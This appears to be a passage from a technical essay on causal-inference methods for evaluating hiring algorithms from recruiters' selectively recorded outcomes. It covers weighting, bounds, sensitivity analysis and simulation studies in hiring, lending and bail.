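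A smooth model can also estimate a propensity well above zero for people who had no chance of an interview. Suppose an accountant would have had a 50% chance (log odds of 0), but a gap in their work history triggers the firm's filter and rules them out. The true effect of the gap on the log odds is minus infinity. A logistic lasso penalises large coefficients, so it might estimate the effect as −3. The accountant's fitted propensity is then 4.7%, which is close to the average for all applicants at the Fortune 500 company and would not stand out in a histogram.

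Zivich and colleagues' invented table has the same problem. Everyone in the group of 15 was treated, but a logistic regression with no interaction term, fitted to the table, estimates that they had about a 6% chance of being untreated. A more flexible model may not help. They report that a random forest, which averages many decision trees, gave estimates close to the logistic regression's when each final group in a tree had to contain at least ten people. With a minimum of five, the forest could estimate a probability of zero.

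With types A and D, the weights sum to 20 when they should sum to about 100, which reveals the problem. Sachdeva and colleagues proved that, with correct propensities, the sum divided by the number of picks equals, on average, the share of picks that have support. The check is noisy in small samples, though. With types A and B and known propensities, chance alone would give the sum a standard deviation of 27, so a sum of 80 could mean that a fifth of the picks lack support, but it could also occur when every pick has support. The check also fails for the economists and programmers, because the model's errors cancel and 20 interviewees appear to represent all 100 picks.

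Large weights show how much the estimate depends on individual people. With a weight of 10 among 100 picks, one person's result moves the estimate by ten points. But only interviewees have weights, so the weights can be small whether support is excellent or absent. For types A and D, the largest weight is 2 because nobody from type D is in the sample. The effective sample size has the same defect. It is 10 for types A and D, nearly as high as the 12 for types A and B, although the records contain nothing about 80 of the 100 picks.

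An analyst can detect this by comparing the weighted interviewees with the picks on each covariate, since type A makes up all of the weighted group and a fifth of the picks. The same comparison misses the gap in the example of the economists and programmers. Half of the weighted group are economists and half applied for business analysis, just as among the picks, so the gap appears only when the analyst tabulates background against job. The 106 variables of *Hiring as Exploration* form 5,565 such pairs, before any combinations of three. A decision tree can do some of this searching by splitting applicants into groups and listing the groups with few or no interviews.

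An analyst should also repeat the checks within each demographic group. Suppose an algorithm picks 100 applicants, of whom 90 have a propensity of 20% and the other ten are Black applicants of a kind that recruiters never interviewed. The weights would add up to about 90 instead of 100, a small shortfall, but the estimate would contain no information about the Black applicants. The risk is greatest when an algorithm selects many more people from a group than the recruiters did. However, the checks are noisier for small groups, and some applicants do not report their race or gender.

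### Trimming and truncation

The two standard responses to thin support are to drop people with low propensities, called trimming, and to cap the weights, called truncation or clipping. Crump, Hotz, Imbens and Mitnik (2009) proposed a widely used rule of thumb for trimming, discarding everyone with a propensity below 10% or above 90%. They designed it for comparing treated and untreated people. At a company that interviews about 5% of applicants, the rule would probably discard most of the pool.

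Trimming changes what is being estimated. If an analyst drops picks with a propensity below 15%, this removes all of type B and the estimate becomes 50%. That is a good estimate of the yield of type A, but the firm wanted to know about an algorithm that mostly picks type B. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) cites Crump and colleagues for the phrase "moving the goalposts", which describes this problem.

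Truncation changes the question less visibly. If the analyst caps the weights at 5, the eight interviewees from type B have weights of 5 instead of 10, so the plain estimate falls from 20% to 15% and the self-normalised estimate rises to 25%. The plain estimate is also less sensitive to individual outcomes, since one more hire in type B moves it by five points instead of ten. But the 25% is the exact yield of a group of 20 people of type A and 40 of type B, which no one proposed to interview. Truncation also does nothing about a structural failure. The weights for types A and D are all 2, so the cap leaves them unchanged.

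Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, describe all such responses as moving some distance from the original question to one that the data can answer. They recommend making this trade-off systematically. In hiring, an analyst could report how many picks each cut-off removes, who they are, and how the estimate changes with the cut-off.

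A firm can also forbid the algorithm to pick unsupported applicants, so that the trimmed estimate describes a rule the firm could use. But the algorithm can then no longer find good applicants of a kind the recruiters always ignored. Sachdeva and colleagues tried this restriction on image-classification and credit-card data, and the restricted algorithm did poorly, they suspect because the restriction removed many of the best actions. Limiting the total share of unsupported choices worked better. It allowed the rule some freedom and did not depend on a regression model being right.

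### Detailed records and consistent recruiters

Support becomes less plausible with each added covariate, because a detailed enough description of applicants predicts almost perfectly whom recruiters will interview. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) analyzes how strong the support assumption becomes as covariates are added. It studies strict overlap, which requires every propensity to lie within fixed, symmetric bounds, such as 10% and 90%.

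Strict overlap limits how different the interviewed and rejected groups can be overall, however many covariates there are, so the more covariates there are, the less the groups can differ on the average one. Suppose recruiters interview half of all applicants, the floor is 10% and the covariates are unrelated to one another. By the formula of D'Amour and colleagues, the two groups can differ by at most 0.27 standard deviations on the average covariate if there are 100 covariates. The limit falls to 0.027 if there are 10,000, a plausible count for software that turns résumé text into numbers. Recruiters who prefer some kinds of résumé to others will easily produce larger differences.

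Trimming gets harder for the same reason. D'Amour and colleagues proved a limit on the share of people with propensities between a floor and one minus that floor. That share is at most the lowest error rate any model could achieve in predicting the decisions, divided by the floor. If a model could predict recruiters' decisions with 99% accuracy, at most 1% / 5%, or 20%, of applicants could have propensities between 5% and 95%.

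These results are somewhat too pessimistic for a résumé screen. IPW needs only the lower bound on the propensity, and only for the applicants the algorithm picks. The number of covariates also matters less if recruiters pay attention to only a few of them, since support on those few is enough. D'Amour and colleagues suggest removing information that predicts the treatment, provided that selection on observables still holds without it. When the firm assigns recruiters at random, the recruiter's identity is a good variable to remove. It affects the chance of an interview but is unrelated to the applicant's prospects, and including it would give low propensities to everyone assigned a strict recruiter.

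Support can also fail because decision-makers agree. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that this is inherent in the selective labels problem. Experts reject cases when they predict a bad outcome, so the cases they find easiest to reject never receive a label. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, in which case the court never learns whether they would have returned for trial.

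Their remedy is to trust the experts where they agree. They fit a model of the human decisions, find the cases that people almost never select, and label those cases with the outcome the experts predicted. They tested this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, using the first call about each of 47,305 children. A call worker decides whether to investigate, and only investigated cases have a usable outcome. With a 5% cut-off, the added labels made little difference to accuracy on the real data, because the model of human decisions found few cases that workers would confidently screen out. In a version with partly simulated labels, where the workers' confident rejections were correct by construction, a model trained only on investigated cases did badly on the unlabelled ones, but this showed only when the test data included the added labels.

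For hiring, the remedy is a restricted form of counting every rejected applicant as a failure. Applied to types A and D, it gives 10%, the same as plain weighting. It is reasonable if recruiters reject type D because its members lack a required licence, but circular if they do so because of shared prejudice or a software filter. De-Arteaga and colleagues say they have not studied consistency that comes from shared bias. The 5% cut-off would also be much too high for a company that interviews about 5% of its applicants, because it would probably label most of the pool as failures.

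### Estimators and bounds for missing support

Some firms' old screening rules had no randomness because software interviewed everyone above a cut-off score. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) proposes an estimator for such records. It uses the old rule's decisions in a small neighbourhood around each case. Near the cut-off, some neighbours got an interview and others did not, so the analyst can compare them. The method does not help with applicants far below the cut-off.

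Another response is to report a range. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits an algorithm's value into a part from supported picks, which it estimates by weighting, and a part from unsupported picks, which it bounds. With no further assumptions, the bounds for types A and D are the 10% and 90% found above. To tighten them, the paper assumes smoothness, which limits how fast the average outcome can change as the covariates change.

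Suppose an analyst believes that the yield of type D is within ten points of type C's 7.3% and within 45 points of type A's 50%. Type D's yield must then be between 5% and 17.3%, and the algorithm's yield must be between 14% and about 24%, which is above the recruiters' 12%. But this conclusion depends on the assumed limits, which the analyst cannot confirm from the records because they contain no interviews of type D. Khan and colleagues recommend varying the limit to see how quickly the range widens. The analyst also has to decide which applicants count as similar, which requires knowledge of the jobs.

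Susmann and colleagues extend the worst-case approach to practical failures. They choose a threshold, estimate the result for people above it, and allow any possible outcome for people below it. Their formulas are for the effect of a treatment on a whole population, but the same reasoning applies to a hiring yield. The range is as wide as the share of picks below the threshold. Suppose 95 of an algorithm's 100 picks are above it, with an estimated yield of 20%. The algorithm's yield is then between 19% and 24%, depending on the other five. For types A and B, a threshold that removed type B would give a range from 10% to 90%, so the method is useful only when a small share of the picks has poor support.

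A higher threshold widens this range but removes the people with the largest weights, which reduces sampling error. Susmann and colleagues construct confidence intervals that remain valid when the analyst tries many thresholds and reports the narrowest interval. In their simulations of practical failures, these intervals were narrower than the conventional ones and contained the true value more reliably. For analysts who prefer a single estimate, they cite Dorn (2025), who showed that a doubly robust estimator with capped weights can have accurate confidence intervals under weak support if the cap is chosen from the data. These methods still assume selection on observables.

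Koo and colleagues combine a threshold with a smoothness assumption, for treatments that vary in amount instead of being a yes or no. They bound each poorly supported case using a nearby case with good support, and keep the original population and question. In simulations, their confidence intervals contained the true value at least as often as they should, while intervals from the standard method, which assumes support, missed it too often. They also studied pesticide exposure among women in California's Salinas Valley. Exposures to several classes of pesticide rise and fall together there, so the data contain few women with a high exposure to one and a low exposure to another. The standard analysis and the bounds led to different conclusions about whether a poorly supported change in exposure would affect the risk of hypertension.

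## Theory: how far hidden selection could move the estimate

The estimated yield of 20% in the four-type example assumes selection on observables for the 82 picks whom the recruiters rejected, ten of type A and 72 of type B. An analyst cannot confirm this assumption from the records, but can calculate how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion, then consider whether the recruiters could plausibly have known enough beyond the records to make it that wrong.

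### Which way the error runs

Weighting overstates the algorithm's yield if recruiters reject people for faults that the database does not show, such as a carelessly written résumé. It did so for the theatre majors whom a recruiter chose by their cover letters.

If the recruiters' private reasons instead favour weak candidates, the estimate will be too low. For example, a recruiter might interview some people as a favour to colleagues, and those people might do worse than rejected applicants with similar records. Private reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as a dislike of a typeface, cause no error.

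Overstatement seems the more likely error, since a recruiter's job is to find people the firm will hire. It also distorts the comparison with the recruiters, because any hidden skill they have inflates the algorithm's estimated yield but not theirs. Their 12% yield is a direct count, since the firm knows what happened to everyone they interviewed.

Tan (2006), in *A Distributional Approach for Causal Inference Using Propensity Scores*, gives a formula for the size of the error. For applicants of one type, it is:

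error = (1 − p(I=1|X)) × (yield among interviewed − yield among rejected)

If the rejected applicants of each type have a yield five points lower than the interviewed ones, the estimate is 2.5 points too high for type A, half of whom the recruiters rejected, and 4.5 points too high for type B, nine-tenths of whom they rejected. Across all 100 picks it is 4.1 points too high, so the true yield is 15.9%. The gap would have to be about 9.8 points to eliminate the algorithm's eight-point lead. The yield of the rejected type B applicants would then be 2.7% instead of 12.5%.

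### Bounds with no assumption at all

The firm hired six of the 18 picks it interviewed. If it would have hired none of the other 82, the algorithm's yield is 6%. If it would have hired all of them, the yield is 88%. The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds of this kind starting in 1989, and they require no assumptions about how recruiters choose.

The range is 82 points wide because the recruiters rejected 82% of the algorithm's picks. D'Amour makes the same point about loans, where the width depends on the share of cases that the software would accept but the loan officers refused. Adding ten times as many applicants from the same firm would not narrow the range.

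These bounds can be useful when that share is small. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges saw an algorithm's bail recommendation for a random subset of hearings. In the 943 hearings where judges did not see it, they imposed cash bail on only 89 people (9.4%) whom the algorithm would have released without it. With so few unknown outcomes, the researchers could show that the algorithm alone misclassified significantly more people than the judges did, both for missed court dates and for new violent crime. In hiring, the share is usually large, since firms want algorithms that find people their recruiters reject.

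Some comparisons also depend on fewer unknown outcomes than others. In *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) point out that cases both decision-makers reject cannot affect the difference between them. Suppose the firm in the example measured accuracy, counting it as correct to interview someone the firm would hire or reject someone it would not. With no assumptions, the recruiters' accuracy is between 1.2% and 91.2% and the algorithm's is between 8.2% and 98.2%. Subtracting one range from the other would put the algorithm anywhere from 83 points worse to 97 points better. But the recruiters and the algorithm reject the same 818 people, whose unknown outcomes affect both accuracies equally. Cancelling these outcomes narrows the range to between 1.2 points worse and 15.2 points better.

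Guerdan and colleagues prove that this cancellation gives no improvement for positive predictive value, their term for what hiring yield measures. Yield is calculated only from the people a screening rule selects, so there is nothing to cancel. Narrowing the bounds of 6% and 88% requires an assumption about the 82.

### The marginal sensitivity model

Tan's marginal sensitivity model is the most common way to assume something weaker than selection on observables. It supposes that recruiters saw some further information U, which together with X would fully account for their choices. It then limits how much knowing U could change the odds of an interview:

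1/L ≤ (odds of interview given X and U) / (odds of interview given X) ≤ L

With L = 1, the hidden information makes no difference and selection on observables holds. With L = 2, an applicant of type B, whose recorded odds are 1 to 9, could have had true odds between 1 to 18 and 2 to 9. The analyst does not have to say what U is in this model.

For a yes-or-no outcome, a limit on the odds becomes a limit on the missing yields. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, show this with Bayes' rule. Let m be the yield among interviewed applicants of some type and r the yield among rejected ones. Then:

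(odds of interview for those the firm would hire) / (odds for the whole type) = m / r

The left side lies between 1/L and L, so r lies between m/L and m × L. The same argument applies to the people the firm would not hire, so 1 − r lies between (1 − m)/L and (1 − m) × L.

For the lower bound in the example, start with the six hires on record. The ten rejected applicants of type A add at least 10 × 50%/L, or 5/L hires, and the 72 of type B add at least 72 × 12.5%/L, or 9/L. Over 100 picks, this gives:

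lowest yield = 0.06 + 0.14/L

At L = 2 the lowest yield is 13% and the highest is 31.5%. In the highest case, the rejected applicants of type B have a yield of 25%, which adds 18 hires. The rejected applicants of type A can have a yield of at most 75%, because under the second limit at least a quarter of them must be people the firm would turn down. They add 7.5 hires. An analyst who forgot the second limit would double type A's yield from 50% to 100% and get a highest yield of 34%.

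A popular method that Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya proposed in 2019 can give a much wider range. From all the weights that the odds limit permits for each interviewed person, it finds those that make the self-normalised estimate as low or as high as possible. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, proved that this range is almost always too wide, because the method allows weights that contradict the records. In the example at L = 2, the weights that produce the lowest estimate add up to 161, although the algorithm made only 100 picks. Sharp bounds, the narrowest that the data and the assumption justify, require the weights in each type to add up to the number of picks of that type.

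| Limit L | Sharp range for the algorithm's yield | Range from the 2019 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 15.3% to 26.2% | 11.9% to 32.0% |
| 2 | 13.0% to 31.5% | 8.1% to 42.5% |
| 3 | 10.7% to 41.3% | 4.7% to 58.1% |
| No limit | 6% to 88% | 0% to 100% |

At L = 3, the older formula allows a yield below 6%, which is impossible because the firm has already hired six of the 100. Dorn and Guo's estimation procedure has guarantees only for continuous outcomes, such as a performance rating. For hiring yield, the Bayes' rule calculation is simpler. None of these methods helps with applicants whom recruiters never interviewed, since there is no m to start from.

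### The tipping point

The algorithm's advantage disappears when its lowest possible yield falls to the recruiters' 12%. Setting 0.06 + 0.14/L equal to 0.12 gives L = 0.14/0.06, or about 2.3. The 2019 formula would give an L of about 1.5, making the result look more fragile than it is.

A factor of 2.3 is easier to judge in terms of whom the recruiters interviewed. For the algorithm's yield to be only 12%, they must have interviewed 70% of the type A applicants whom the firm would hire and 39% of those it would not. In type B, the figures would be 21% and 9%. So among applicants with identical records, recruiters would need to be roughly twice as likely to pick those the firm would hire as those it would not. Whether they could do this depends on how much they see that the database omits, and it would be impossible if they read only the fields the analyst has.

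Tan's study of right heart catheterisation, a procedure for critically ill patients, shows how small a tipping point can be. Among 5,735 patients, estimated 30-day survival after adjusting for 75 covariates was 64.0% with the procedure and 69.2% without it. An L of 1.5 was enough to explain away the apparent harm. Tan notes that this allows sicker patients to have 2.25 times the odds of receiving the procedure as healthier ones with the same covariates. The figure is 1.5 squared because L compares each person's odds with the average for their type, so one person's odds can be 1.5 times the average while another's are the average divided by 1.5.

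An older model by Rosenbaum directly limits the ratio between two such people, so a value of 2 in that model is a stricter assumption than L = 2 here. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) treats both models as members of one family. Each model in the family uses a single number to limit how far the hidden information among treated people may differ from the hidden information among everyone with the same covariates. The models measure this difference in different ways, so an analyst who reports a tipping point has to name the model used.

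The tipping point of 2.3 is weak reassurance because it also has sampling error. It depends as heavily as the estimate does on the single hire in type B. With one more hire there, the tipping point would be about 3.8, and with none, the algorithm would trail the recruiters even without hidden selection.

### What value of L is plausible

Tan describes two ways to use the model. An analyst can either report the tipping point and leave readers to judge it, or decide in advance which values of L are plausible and report the range they imply. Tan warns that deciding which values are plausible can be "enormously difficult", partly because the meaning of L depends on the covariates already in the analysis. Two firms could both report L = 2, one with 106 covariates and one with five, and be making very different claims about their recruiters.

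An analyst can gauge how strong hidden selection might be by removing a recorded covariate, estimating the propensities again and measuring how far each applicant's odds of an interview move. Suppose that types A and B differ only in that type A applicants had a relevant internship. Without the internship data, the 100 applicants look identical, and recruiters interviewed 18 of them, which gives odds of 0.22. With it, the odds are 1 for type A and 0.11 for type B. Leaving out the internship therefore changes the odds by a factor of 4.6 for type A and about 2 for type B. If recruiters might have seen something unrecorded that was as informative as an internship, a tipping point of 2.3 is too low to be reassuring.

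This benchmark can be too pessimistic, because under the model, hidden information is as closely related to the outcome as the limit on the odds allows. Suppose an analyst lacked the internship data and chose L = 4.6. The pooled yield is 33%, and the lowest possible yield would be 12%, but adding the internship data lowers the estimate only to 20%. A covariate can have a big effect on who gets an interview and little effect on who gets hired, so the analyst should also check how much the yield estimate changes when the covariate is left out.

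The benchmark can also be too optimistic. If the data include both the rank and the region of an applicant's university, removing one may barely change the propensities because the other carries much of the same information. Something the firm never recorded, such as a recommendation over lunch, may not overlap with the recorded covariates in this way and could matter more than any one of them. The analyst must also choose which applicants' shifts in odds to compare with L. L limits the shift for every applicant, so the typical shift understates how large L must be, but the largest shift among thousands of applicants may come from one unusual case or from noise in the propensity model.

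A firm that still has the original applications could measure part of the hidden information. It could code details that the database lacks, such as the exact university, from a few hundred résumés and test how much they improve predictions of the recruiters' choices. This would not capture what recruiters heard by phone or from colleagues.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes another benchmark. Policymakers usually set the limit L from their own beliefs, but when a different method gives credible bounds on the quantity being estimated, the analyst can raise L until the model's range becomes wider than those bounds. The paper does this for a study of US job training, using the study's random assignment of eligibility. In hiring, random assignment of applicants to recruiters could serve the same purpose.

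### Limiting outcomes instead of odds

Rambachan and colleagues object that it is hard to reason about how hidden factors affected the decisions of judges, doctors or managers. They propose that analysts instead directly limit how much outcomes could differ between selected and unselected people with the same covariates. A limit of zero is equivalent to assuming selection on observables, and having no limit gives Manski's worst-case bounds.

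A hiring manager may find it easier to answer a question about outcomes. The manager might say, for example, that rejected applicants would be at least half as likely to be hired as interviewed ones with the same record, but no more likely than them. In the four-type example, this puts the algorithm's yield between 13% and 20%. The marginal sensitivity model with L = 2 gives the same lower bound, but it also allows rejected applicants to be better than interviewed ones, which this manager doesn't believe.

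The framework also covers proxy outcomes, which are related to the missing outcome and recorded for everyone. In lending, a proxy might be whether someone defaulted on a different loan, and in hiring, whether an applicant soon got a similar job elsewhere. The analyst must assume that the proxy matches the true outcome as often among rejected applicants as among interviewed ones. Suppose it matched for seven of the eight type B interviewees, and four of the 72 rejected type B applicants found a similar job. The proxy should then be wrong for nine of the 72 rejected applicants, so between five and 13 of the 72 would have been hired. If the rejected type A applicants are like the interviewed ones, the algorithm's yield is between 16% and 24%. The assumption about the proxy could easily fail, because other employers may reject people for the same hidden faults.

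Rambachan and colleagues tested their methods on 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third became loans, and the bank knew who defaulted only among those. The researchers compared a credit score built from those loans with one that allowed unfunded applicants to be up to twice as likely to default as similar funded ones. If the bank lent to the safest third of applicants under each score, the two scores would lead to different decisions on 10.1% of all applications.

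Rambachan and colleagues then asked whether the ordinary score is less accurate for poorer applicants. Assuming no hidden selection, its mean squared error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The ranges for the two groups overlap only if the analysis allows unfunded applicants to be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. They call this factor the breakdown level, and it works like the tipping point above. The difference between the income groups was less robust on a second measure of accuracy, the score's ability to rank defaulters above non-defaulters. That difference was small, and a factor of 1.25 was enough to make it disappear.

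## Simulations in which the true answer is known

An analyst with real hiring records cannot measure the error in an IPW estimate, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. In a simulation, the analyst generates applicants, assigns each one an outcome, and hides the outcomes of those the simulated firm rejects. The analyst computes the IPW estimate from the remaining data and compares it with the true value. Over many simulated datasets, the average error is the estimator's bias, and the spread of the errors reflects its variance. The root mean squared error (RMSE) combines the two into a measure of typical error.

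A simulation can show that a formula fails even when its assumptions hold, or measure how quickly it fails as an assumption breaks. It cannot show that the assumptions hold at a real firm, because the analyst chose the rules that generate the simulated data.

### Three invented hiring processes

The simulation closest to hiring comes from Amazon's hiring scientists. Bakhos and colleagues wanted to know how well a pre-hire assessment predicts job performance, which is usually measured by the correlation between assessment scores and later performance. To estimate this correlation for all applicants, not only those hired, they weighted each hire by the overall hiring rate divided by that person's estimated probability of being hired, then computed the correlation from the weighted data. The target group is the same as it would be for an algorithm that picked every applicant.

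They generated data from three "stories":

- In the Linear story, performance rises with the score along the same straight line for everyone. The chance of being hired depends on performance, and the printed settings imply that the firm hires about 16% of candidates.
- In the Overfit story, 30% of candidates are strong and the assessment predicts their performance. The other 70% are weak, and for them it predicts nothing. The firm hires half of the strong candidates and 5% of the weak ones, so the assessment looks better among hires than it is. In one example dataset, the correlation is 0.780 among hires and 0.491 among all candidates.
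- In the Well-fit story, half of the candidates are strong and the firm uses the same two hiring rates. Here the assessment looks worse among hires than it is, with a correlation of 0.643 against 0.709 in the example.

For each story, Bakhos and colleagues drew 1,000 datasets at each of three sizes: 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 candidates. They estimated propensities by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to the log odds of each candidate's true probability of being hired, rather than by fitting a model. A candidate with a true chance of 10% would typically get an estimate between 4% and 23%.

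The appendix seems to contain two misprints. It draws hiring probabilities from a Beta(10(1 − s), 10s) distribution, where s is the group's hiring rate. Its mean is 1 − s, which would be 95% for weak candidates instead of the 5% in the list of settings. The two parameters are probably in the wrong order, because weak candidates would otherwise make up most of the hires, and the text describes them as a minority. The appendix also gives strong and weak candidates the same average score. That would cap the correlation among all candidates in the Overfit story at about 0.3, well below the 0.491 in the example, so the strong candidates presumably scored higher on average.

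### Corrections from personnel psychology

Personnel psychologists call this problem range restriction, because hires usually span a narrower range of scores than candidates do, and a narrower range usually weakens a correlation. Their standard corrections date from the 1940s. The best known, Case II, applies when the firm selected people on the score itself:

corrected correlation = r·u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

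Here r is the correlation among hires and u is the standard deviation of scores among all candidates divided by that among hires. If r is 0.30 and u is 1.5, the corrected correlation is 0.43. The formula assumes that the straight line and the scatter around it are the same for people the firm did not hire.

Case I makes the same assumption but applies when the firm selected on performance. Case V covers selection on something unrecorded, such as an interviewer's overall impression. It requires the spread of both scores and performance among all candidates, and while someone running a simulation knows the spread of performance, a firm does not.

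*Correction for Range Restriction in Meta‐Analysis Revisited* found Case V very accurate in its own simulations. Psychologists still disagree about how to use corrections for range restriction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that earlier reviews of hiring tests had misapplied them, and their own revised estimates of the tests' validity were often quite different. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, called the resulting ranking of 25 selection procedures "flawed and misleading".

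Hiring yield adds a difficulty because each outcome is either yes or no. In *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016) point out that the few corrections for such outcomes ignore the unknown success rate among all applicants. They treated the unobserved outcomes as missing data and filled them in by multiple imputation, a method related to outcome regression.

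### Which estimators came closest

The table gives the average error in the correlation for the smallest and largest datasets.

| Method | Linear, 1,000 | Linear, 100,000 | Overfit, 1,000 | Overfit, 100,000 | Well-fit, 1,000 | Well-fit, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.021 | −0.020 | 0.129 | 0.122 | −0.149 | −0.151 |
| Case I | 0.047 | 0.004 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
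| Case II | −0.015 | −0.016 | 0.150 | 0.143 | −0.080 | −0.081 |
| Case V | 0.037 | 0.003 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Plain weighting | −0.080 | −0.101 | −0.091 | −0.128 | −0.160 | −0.157 |
| Self-normalised weighting | −0.009 | −0.004 | 0.017 | −0.022 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Plain, truncated | −0.098 | −0.101 | −0.002 | −0.075 | −0.055 | −0.098 |
| Self-normalised, truncated | −0.013 | −0.004 | 0.037 | −0.008 | −0.006 | 0.000 |

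Plain weighting did badly in every scenario. In the Linear scenario, where the correlation among hires was already close to the true value, it made the error about five times larger on the biggest datasets. In the Well-fit scenario, it was slightly worse than no correction. In the Overfit scenario, the traditional corrections all made the estimates worse, and more data did not help.

Self-normalised weighting stayed within about 0.02 of the truth throughout, but its bias did not always shrink with more data. In the Overfit story, the bias went from 0.017 to −0.007 to −0.022 as the datasets grew.

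Bakhos and colleagues recommend truncated self-normalised weighting because it also has lower variance. They show this in scatter plots, but their table reports only bias, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. They cap each weight at the average weight times the square root of the number of hires, so the cap loosens as the data grow. This is probably why truncation almost removed the error of plain weighting in small Overfit datasets (−0.002) but not in large ones (−0.075).

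### Why noisy propensities hurt plain weighting

Bakhos and colleagues traced the error of plain weighting to noise in the propensities. The noise is symmetric in the log odds, but each weight is one divided by a probability, so underestimates distort the weights more than overestimates do. A candidate with a true chance of 10% should have a weight of 10. If the noise lowers the log odds by 1, the weight is 25.5, and if it raises them by 1, the weight is 4.3, for an average of 14.9. Over the whole bell curve of noise, the average weight is 15.8.

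In the Linear story, this inflation makes the weights add up to about 1.55 times the number of candidates. The true average score is −2, but plain weighting puts it at about −3.1. A correlation depends on how far each score lies from the average, so a wrong average makes the scores look too spread out and the correlation too small. Calculating the bias from the printed settings gives about −0.10, which matches the table. Because the error depends on where the scoring scale starts, adding two points to everyone's score would reduce the bias of plain weighting to less than 0.01 without changing the true correlation.

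This quirk does not apply to hiring yield, where inflated weights directly raise the plain estimate. With the same noise in the four-type example, where the true yield is 20%, the plain estimate would average about 29%. The self-normalised estimate would be about 19% in large samples, because the inflation is similar for types A and B and mostly cancels out.

This noise also makes the propensity estimates miscalibrated, meaning that the firm does not hire 4% of the candidates whose estimate is 4%. A crude but calibrated propensity model gives weights that add up correctly on average. The simulation is therefore a harsher test of plain weighting than a firm would face if it followed Bakhos and colleagues' advice to check calibration.

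### Hidden selection

The design does not test selection on observables, because the estimator starts from a noisy copy of each candidate's true hiring probability and so has access to whatever the firm acted on. In the Linear story, that probability is a function of performance itself, so no analyst could calculate it from application records. In the other two stories, hiring depends on whether a candidate is strong or weak. The noisy copy contains much of that information, which a real firm would have to infer from the covariates.

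Selective hiring also distorts a correlation less than it would an average such as hiring yield. Under the printed settings, hires in the Linear story perform about 0.75 standard deviations better than the average candidate, yet the correlation among them is off by only 0.02. Suppose an analyst's only covariate were an assessment score whose correlation with performance was 0.35. Weighting by the score would still overstate the average candidate's performance by about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

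Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, tested hidden selection for a prediction model that moves to a new population, as when a firm takes an algorithm built in one city to another. They simulated a trait that affected the outcome and also made it less likely to be recorded. As they strengthened the trait step by step, every estimator became more biased. The doubly robust estimator and plain weighting did best while the hidden trait was weak or moderate, but all the methods deteriorated when it was strong.

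When selection depended only on recorded covariates, both methods were close to unbiased on fully simulated data, and the doubly robust one had the smaller RMSE. Ulichney and Coston also ran a semi-synthetic test, which combined 26 real characteristics of intensive-care patients with simulated outcomes. They made older patients both riskier and less likely to have a recorded outcome, and kept the share of recorded outcomes near 30%. The doubly robust estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the original one. Plain weighting was clearly biased, even though selection depended only on recorded covariates.

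Inverse-propensity weighting also fails to correct for hidden selection when it is used to train algorithms. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses 10,459 home loans with known repayment. It constructs a hidden variable from the part of repayment that the recorded features could not predict, and simulates ten loan officers who use that variable in their decisions. Over 50 repetitions, models trained with inverse-propensity weights were about as accurate as models trained on the approved loans with no correction.

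### Loans approved at random

If a lender approves some loans at random, it can learn whether applicants it would normally reject repay them. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,967 such loans from Monedo, an online lender in Spain, along with 39,579 ordinary approvals and 18,047 rejections. Among the randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those approved in the ordinary way.

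One measure Kozodoi and colleagues use is the default rate among the 20% to 40% of applicants whom a credit score rates safest. This is close to a hiring yield with the outcome reversed. The RMSE against the random sample was 3.6 percentage points for an evaluation that used only past approvals, and 3.2 points after reweighting those approvals. On a measure of how well the score ranks applicants, reweighting was slightly worse than not reweighting. The doubly robust estimator was off by 11.7 points. They attribute its error to the 2,409 covariates, which made the outcome hard to predict, and to the changes they had to make to apply the method to loans.

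Reweighting probably did so little because Monedo's approvals were fully automated. Applicants with poor enough scores had no chance of a loan, so common support failed, meaning there were no approved applicants with similar scores to weight up. Human recruiters decide less consistently than an automated cut-off, so weighting should be more useful in hiring.

The best method, with an error of 1.3 points, was a form of outcome regression that did not use weights. Kozodoi and colleagues took the default probabilities that an earlier credit score gave to the rejected applicants, drew random outcomes from them many times, and averaged the results. A firm whose recruiters record only "interview" or "reject" does not have such probabilities.

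They also simulated lending in which staff overrode some of the software's decisions based on a trait the score did not include. The doubly robust estimate of the default rate was off by more than ten points on average. The method based on old scores also became less accurate as overrides increased, but it stayed closest to the truth.

### Rare successes

Even without hidden selection, an estimate is noisy when successes are rare. Hayashi, Goda and Saito (2025) studied this in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Matching Markets* on Wantedly Visit, a job platform that recommends job seekers to companies. Matches are rare because a company must send a message and the job seeker must reply. Plain weighting multiplies the noise in these matches, and doubly robust estimation leaves the variance from that noise unchanged.

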